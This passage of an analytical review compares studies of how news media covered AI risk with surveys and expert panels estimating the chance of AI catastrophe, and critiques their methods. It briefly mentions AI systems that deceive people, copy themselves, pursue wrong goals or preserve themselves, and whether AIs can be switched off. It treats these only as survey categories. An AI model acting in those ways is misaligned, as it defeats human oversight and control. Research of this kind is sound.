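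Roe and Perkins conclude that coverage was often sensationalised, partly because imminent destruction "does not seem to be an accurate assessment" of the risk. This is their own judgement, and they cite no survey of AI researchers to support it. They also have no headlines from before ChatGPT's launch, so they can describe how much the headlines of early 2023 emphasised danger, but not whether ChatGPT increased that emphasis.

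### Studies that found sober or critical coverage

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester, they found less hype than critics of the press had claimed. All three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as unsettled, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama".

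They reject the charge that journalists systematically promoted AI, but this doesn't mean the coverage was calm. They also found that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. Magalhães still blames the newspapers for helping the big technology companies, because a reader who believes that AI is inevitable has little reason to resist it. The same article can therefore alarm readers about AI and help promote it.

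Vicsek et al. offer better evidence that coverage was sober, but only for the period before ChatGPT. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Agreement scores between the coders were generally above 0.80.

The lead for benefits depends heavily on the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in the *Times* and 29% in the *Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

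The articles seldom described frightening drawbacks. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as clunky systems or unmet promises. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Journalists that year mostly criticised AI for doing too little, and a measure that recorded only "negative" coverage would have grouped that criticism with fears that AI would do too much.

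Tone also varied with who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such person. Reporters may have looked for critics when they already had a critical story in mind, so the quotations may not have caused the tone.

### Dates, outlets and measures

A good part of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies cover. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded end in June 2022, just after Ryazanov and colleagues' begin. The press could easily have been mildly favourable in 2021 and more worried by the spring of 2023. Even within the earlier period, the hand-coders on Ryazanov's team found that AI was the source of danger in only about a third of the danger sentences.

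The change probably didn't come with the launch itself. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, scored 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets with software that counts emotional words. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, but Paluch found no reliable overall drop in tone between the month before ChatGPT's launch and the month after. The search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT, but an immediate wave of alarm should still have shown up to some extent in the results. A gradual rise over the following months would fit both studies.

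Paluch also measured talk about the future separately and found that it became more positive while overall tone worsened. A single score for both would have hidden this difference. Studies that subtract negative from positive sentiment have a similar problem, because increases in the two offset each other. According to Paluch's summary, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) found that both increased after 2022.

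Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, traced the phrase "existential risk" in British newspapers back to 2007 and found that the subject became a major talking point at the end of May 2023, when hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement about extinction. All three studies of rising or widespread danger language stopped collecting data at about that time. Roe and Perkins stopped on 30 May, the day of the statement, and the other two teams stopped on 31 May, so their results mostly describe worries that came before the statement.

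The choice of outlets explains some of the remaining difference. The *Journal* and the *Post* differed by almost 30 points in the same year, more than most of the changes researchers attribute to ChatGPT. Vicsek's team studied three subscription newspapers, while Ryazanov's excluded paywalled sites.

The choice of measure matters more for judging how alarmed coverage was than for judging whether it became more alarmed. The *Guardian* appears in both headline studies. Roe and Perkins classified 32% of its headlines as impending danger. On Sanguinetti and Palomo's index, its headlines scored 6% lower for anxiety after the launch but still ranked second highest among the ten newspapers. Someone could cite the 32% to call the *Guardian* alarmist or the 6% drop to say it had calmed down.

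Sanguinetti and Palomo found that negative sentiment in headlines rose by 58.84% after ChatGPT's launch and positive sentiment fell by 26.46%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

### Alarmed compared with other news

Much of journalism is bad news, so a negative tone in AI articles means little without a comparison. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that the same search found but that were not mainly about AI. The AI articles came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models labelled the tone of each article and stated the lesson it conveyed.

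In North America, an estimated 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the other news articles. In the other three regions, the estimates for AI articles were between 12.8% and 14.7%, again lower than for the other news articles.

North American articles about AI also drew cautionary lessons more often than the comparison articles, by 15.1 percentage points. When Piper and Pearman compared articles of similar tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. They conclude that the caution largely reflects a negative style of journalism rather than a special fear of AI. The adjustment could remove too much, however, because the negative tone of an article about a frightening AI risk comes partly from the risk itself. The comparison group also isn't a random sample of news, since every article in it contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Even so, these figures make it hard to argue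 that North American journalists singled out AI for negative coverage in those years.

### Tone in 2025 and 2026

Studies have measured the tone of more recent coverage, but none repeats the frame analysis of 2022 and 2023. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classified 18.3% as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. This looks far calmer than the British headlines of early 2023, but Roe and Perkins sorted those by theme, so a flatly worded headline about job losses could be classed as neutral in the newer study and as impending danger in theirs.

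In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), human coders rated 47% of 498 articles as positive. All of the articles were about AI in Danish companies, so they were unlikely to discuss human extinction.

The only broad figures for 2026 are CARMA's. Sanchis reports that the share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the share of negative articles rose from 13% to 28%. The 2026 sample was wider, but that probably can't explain why the negative share more than doubled.

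Sanchis attributes the extra negativity to military uses of AI, lawsuits, faked images, cybercrime and job losses. Little of it had to do with machines escaping control. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in CARMA's 2025 coverage but fell behind cybercrime and misinformation in 2026, as coverage shifted towards harms that were already happening.

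## Asking researchers how likely a catastrophe is

News coverage in the first half of 2026 shifted towards harms that were already happening. Near the end of that period, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about much larger harms. Their answers are recent, but many of the panellists are economists or policy staff. The main source for the opinions of AI researchers alone is still a survey from October 2023, and people have argued about its results since they appeared.

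### An expert panel in 2026

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI and its effects. In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered a round of questions (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). They were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. The researchers also survey about 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

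The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe by its own definition, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

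| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold.

Each column assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the median answers for 2050 and thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress. The forecaster's overall probability is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%. An article that quoted the 5% without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress would more than double the forecaster's estimate.

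In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to step in first.

The panel mostly expects smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Fewer expected people to deliberately turn AI into a weapon.

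Another expert panel seems to contradict these figures, but it treated $100 billion in losses as enough for a catastrophe, the same sum the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its smaller event. The 272 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical countermeasures, that was still true of 5 of the 24, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

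### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the October 2023 survey, and a journal published the results in October 2025. Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those finished the survey.

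Each respondent received one of three randomly chosen questions about extinction. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, but with "within the next 100 years" added.

All respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

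| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The scenario in the second question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have led to higher answers by making the danger easier to imagine.

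Researchers did not become more pessimistic on the fourth question after ChatGPT's release. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. Warnings about AI on popular news sites roughly tripled between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, but the survey provides no evidence that growing pessimism among researchers in general caused the increase. Researchers did expect the technology sooner. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047.

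The survey also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
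| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

Researchers rated misinformation as the most concerning scenario, but they didn't necessarily think it more dangerous than extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the ratings don't show which.

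The group has since published its 2024 round, which 1,580 researchers answered. The summary, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the rest of its title. It also describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

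### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Suppose nine researchers answer the first extinction question with 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 148, divided by nine, or 16.4%. Four of the nine, or 44%, give at least 10%. All three figures are close to the real survey results.

If the most worried researcher's answer drops from 90% to 45%, the mean drops to 11.4% and the median stays the same. If instead the middle researcher's answer rises from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean barely rises, to 17%. People like to answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. Something like this probably happened with the real question about losing control of AI. Its median was twice as high as the first question's, although the share of people giving at least 10% was only four percentage points higher,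 a difference that could be due to chance.

The median reflects a typical researcher's estimate, while the mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. A journalist could therefore report 5%, 16% or "nearly half of researchers see at least a one in ten chance" from the same set of answers.

### Leading questions and sponsors

Grace replied to the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Some of the replies are better than others.

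Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, objected to the instruction to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could be made to support an alarming conclusion. But only the last of the four questions about extinction or similar outcomes includes that instruction, and its answers had the lowest mean. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

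Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Varying the wording doesn't solve this, because two people who answer 5% may have different events in mind. AI Impacts largely concedes the point. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out the other outcome the question covered.

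Critics also object to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American noted that several of AI Impacts' backers promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. AI Impacts answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased. The team also registered its analysis in advance and released the anonymised answers. All this makes rigged results unlikely, but it does less to address the complaint that wealthy donors influence which questions researchers are asked.

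### The 85% who did not answer

The low response rate is a more serious problem. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, one reader suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

A 15% response rate alone rules out very little. In the first extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If none of the people who ignored the invitation would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be 7%. If all of them would have, it would be 92%. Both extremes are implausible, but even a moderate bias could change the headline median. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of those invited, and the median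 for the whole group would be below 5%.

AI Impacts offers several pieces of evidence against a large bias. The invitation didn't mention risk, hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about it, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject little or not at all also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have produced that figure.

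However, this test can't detect missing sceptics. Anyone who refuses because the questions seem silly, as Dietterich more or less did, is absent from every subgroup. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions about such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are far too few to show whether sceptics are missing.

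Grace and colleagues also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. Women and people working in industry were about two-thirds as common among the respondents. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, had suspected that senior people would be too busy to reply. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among respondents with at least twenty years in their field.

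One known bias makes the result too low. People in Asia were less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

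The paper's appendix is inconsistent about how much opinions differ between people who had thought a lot about the issue and people who had thought little about it. One table shows that 71% of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the second. Another table lists the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. For extinction or disempowerment, the paper gives medians of 9% for the first group and 5% for the second, which seem more plausible.

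Mitchell's other criticism, that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI ethics, such as the one on fairness, accountability and transparency, has no good answer. The survey expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023 and the results hardly changed, but none of the six specialises in ethics.

### Guesses, percentages and odds

Dietterich also doubts that people who fill in such a survey analyse the risk carefully, and the answers on timing support him. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If a small change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, there is no reason to treat the 5% estimate as precise.

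AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends asking for them on two grounds. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Governments also have to base their decisions on somebody's guess. The first argument is enough to justify using the survey here, because comparing researchers' beliefs with news coverage doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate.

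To interpret researchers' estimates of catastrophe, readers need to know that the researchers mean the numbers they write. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which Ezra Karger and coauthors asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI in two ways. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. A reduction that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

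AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is minute but feels they must give a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny chance. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are better.

The first reply is persuasive only if people begin with a tiny number and then round it. If they have no number in mind, which is possible, an empty box for a percentage suggests something like 5%, while a list of freak accidents suggests odds of one in millions. Karger's team also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which mattered. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates and may be harder to sway. A future survey could test this by giving half of its respondents the "1 in X"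 version.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording, and revised its first report on the panel after an error involving a question framed as a "metaprediction", in which people forecast what others will conclude rather than giving their own view.

### Who is asked

In 2022 Karger's team asked several groups of specialists how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The table compares three of the groups' answers with results from two later surveys. The last row comes from a February 2026 poll of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields.

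| Group | Asked in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 experts on existential risk | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The first three groups answered the same question in the same year, yet the existential-risk experts' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters'. The AI experts' figure is very uncertain, with a range of about 0.5% to 10%, so it could easily match the existential-risk experts' figure.

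The safety leaders' median was five times that of the AI authors for nearly the same event. Even the least worried of the 59 leaders gave 5%, the typical answer among AI authors. Two more years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, and so may selection, since people rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they consider far-fetched. The leaders also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that a future without humans in charge might not be bad.

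*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question before the event began, a higher figure than in the surveys of researchers. Individual researchers have also given much higher figures than the surveys. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these researchers chose to speak out, their opinions are weak evidence of how common such opinions are.

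Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the reasons for such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
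| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were overstated. The two views are compatible, and a journalist could base a story on either number.

The safety researchers' averages are less reliable than they look. They probably come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also been through the fellowship programme that funded the study.

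Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. In the sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Participants' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology.

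## Asking researchers what worries them most

In most of these surveys, respondents judged dangers named in the questions. To learn which dangers researchers would raise unprompted, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked them an open-ended question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About one answer in thirty mentioned existential risk.

### From 99,516 invitations to 3,718 answers

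The team began with 43,325 papers in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics that researchers had posted to a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors up to three times and offered no payment.

This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, which consisted of people who had published at leading AI venues. The broader group includes social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it as a tool, although three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so probably few worked at the companies that build the largest models.

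| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their London survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey, and considers the London survey's methods worse in most ways that matter. But the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for the London survey. AI Impacts' rate was about twice as high by the first count and more than twice as high by the second, probably helped by the $50 it paid.

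In October 2025, AI Impacts also complained that outsiders couldn't check how the London team chose its survey population. The team's March 2026 paper answers much of this complaint by describing where the names came from. The paper is less clear about why the analysis leaves out 1,058 completed surveys, a fifth of the total. The team says only that it kept completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. If that explains all the exclusions, 1,058 people completed the survey without ticking the box, which seems oddly high.

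The most serious criticism concerns non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report comparing the people who answered with those who didn't. Three in ten of those who started the survey didn't finish it, compared with one in twenty for AI Impacts, although some may only have opened the first page. A questionnaire about responsibility and the public's role in AI might appeal most to researchers who already care about AI's present effects on society, which would push extinction down the list of worries.

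### Sorting the answers

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including an "other" category, and assigned each answer to up to three of them. The table shows the eight most common worries and four that concern very advanced AI or loss of control.

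| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the researchers' concerns. More researchers worried about hype, or about the public misunderstanding AI, than about extinction. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, as if they lived in a science-fiction film. Critics of doom coverage and critics of boosterism could both cite that complaint in support of their views.

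Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper gives no score for agreement between coders, though most of the better news studies do. Some boundaries between categories are hard to see. "Misuse" is supposed to mean incorrect or inappropriate use, not deliberate harm, yet the paper's example describes AI as "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands".

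### Testing the 3% figure

About 126 people gave answers that the team classed as existential risk. That is a small group, but every group was small because the answers were divided among so many categories. The average category received 2.7% of answers, slightly less than existential risk, and even the most common worry received only about one in ten.

The team also coded existential risk separately from three related worries. An answer saying that humanity will build a superintelligence, lose control of it and die out could count as advanced AI, alignment and control, and existential risk, so one person would add to three rows of the table. Across the survey, answers fairly often received more than one code. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes.

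The four shares add up to 10.4% (3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.0), which is the combined share only if no answer had more than one of these codes. At the other extreme, if every answer in the three smaller categories was also coded as alignment and control, the combined share would be 4.0%.

Another group of worries gives a rough idea of the likely overlap. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and the team reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the overlap between advanced AI and loss of control were similarly small, their combined share would be nearly 10%. The real figure is probably lower, because people who fear extinction from AI are especially likely to mention losing control of it. The published shares don't show how many respondents mentioned both, so finding the exact figure would require counting them in the coded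 answers.

Merging categories would therefore raise the 3% considerably, perhaps to double or more. It wouldn't make loss of control the leading worry, since the four categories about how people use AI would still be more than twice as large. Not all the merged answers concern extinction, either. The paper's example of alignment and control is trusting AI with important decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which could describe software that approves loans. But an answer about terrorists using AI to design a virus would probably count as malicious use, so the existential category leaves out some fears of catastrophe.

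Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She still considers such fears a small fraction of the whole, which is a fair description of researchers' *main* worries.

Many researchers may take existential risk seriously even if few name it as their greatest worry. The same survey found this pattern for training data, which only 1.1% of answers named as the greatest worry, although more than 65% of respondents wanted limits on the public text and images that companies may use to train their models.

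O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That inference is doubtful because 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so respondents may have meant something modest or far off. Still, if they expect human-level AI, their greater worry about misuse doesn't clearly show that they see the technology as normal.

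Beliefs about AGI did affect what people wrote. Hype was the greatest worry for 10% of those who doubted that AGI was inevitable, but for only 2% of those who thought it was. Existential risk was the greatest worry for 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. The paper describes these last two figures as also covering alignment, but they look too low for that unless the two categories overlapped almost completely.

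### Hopeful about AI, and worried about it

The team reports that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Tech Brew (2025) divides that figure into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who thought the two roughly equal. Another 9% thought the risks were greater. The headline "Nearly nine in ten researchers are positive about AI" would therefore be misleading, because it would count the 33% as positive.

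The British public was more pessimistic than the researchers. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 57% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. More than a third believed AI couldn't improve people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

When researchers and the public chose harms from a list, however, they agreed on the top three. Among researchers, 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey's first full report, researchers also thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. So researchers may be more hopeful than the public and still want newspapers to cover the risks.

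Luye Bao and coauthors found the same mixture in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they contacted. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits, and 25.3% were sceptical. A single scale from "worried" to "hopeful" would place many of the scientists who saw both in the middle, next to people with no strong opinion.

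*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults, whom the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed in August 2024. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members for a report published in 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This may partly explain why so few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry in 2024. Someone may think AGI is inevitable, as half of the London sample did, but expect it to need discoveries that nobody has made yet. In the association's survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks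 and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

### A panel of risk specialists

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and panellists may then change their answers. This removes disagreements that come from misreading a question, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person.

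For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. These are the experts mentioned earlier who treated a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people whom they had listed themselves or other panellists had recommended, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so must have come through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than other experts.

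The panel considered 24 risks, the subdivisions of the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

Suppose a panellist gives a risk 10 points for minor harm, 40 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic. The expected severity is 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The study reports the panel's averages for both. These are the five risks with the highest severity, assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against them, together with the chance of catastrophe if they do take practical ones:

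| Risk | Severity | Catastrophe, no new measures | Catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are an AI system's abilities to do things such as deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. The resulting harm can come from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

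The order of the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Ranking the risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe would change the list. The panel gave AI that pursues the wrong goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the figure for false information. AI with the wrong goals still missed the top five because the list ranks risks by severity, which also counts smaller harms.

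Of the 18 risks that the panel gave at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, five stayed above 10% with practical measures: the three shown in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which helps explain the last two. The organisers raised this threshold from $10 billion after a trial because some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. The percentages therefore don't show how likely the panel thought mass death was. They also can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories and one catastrophe could make another more likely.

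### Where the rankings agree

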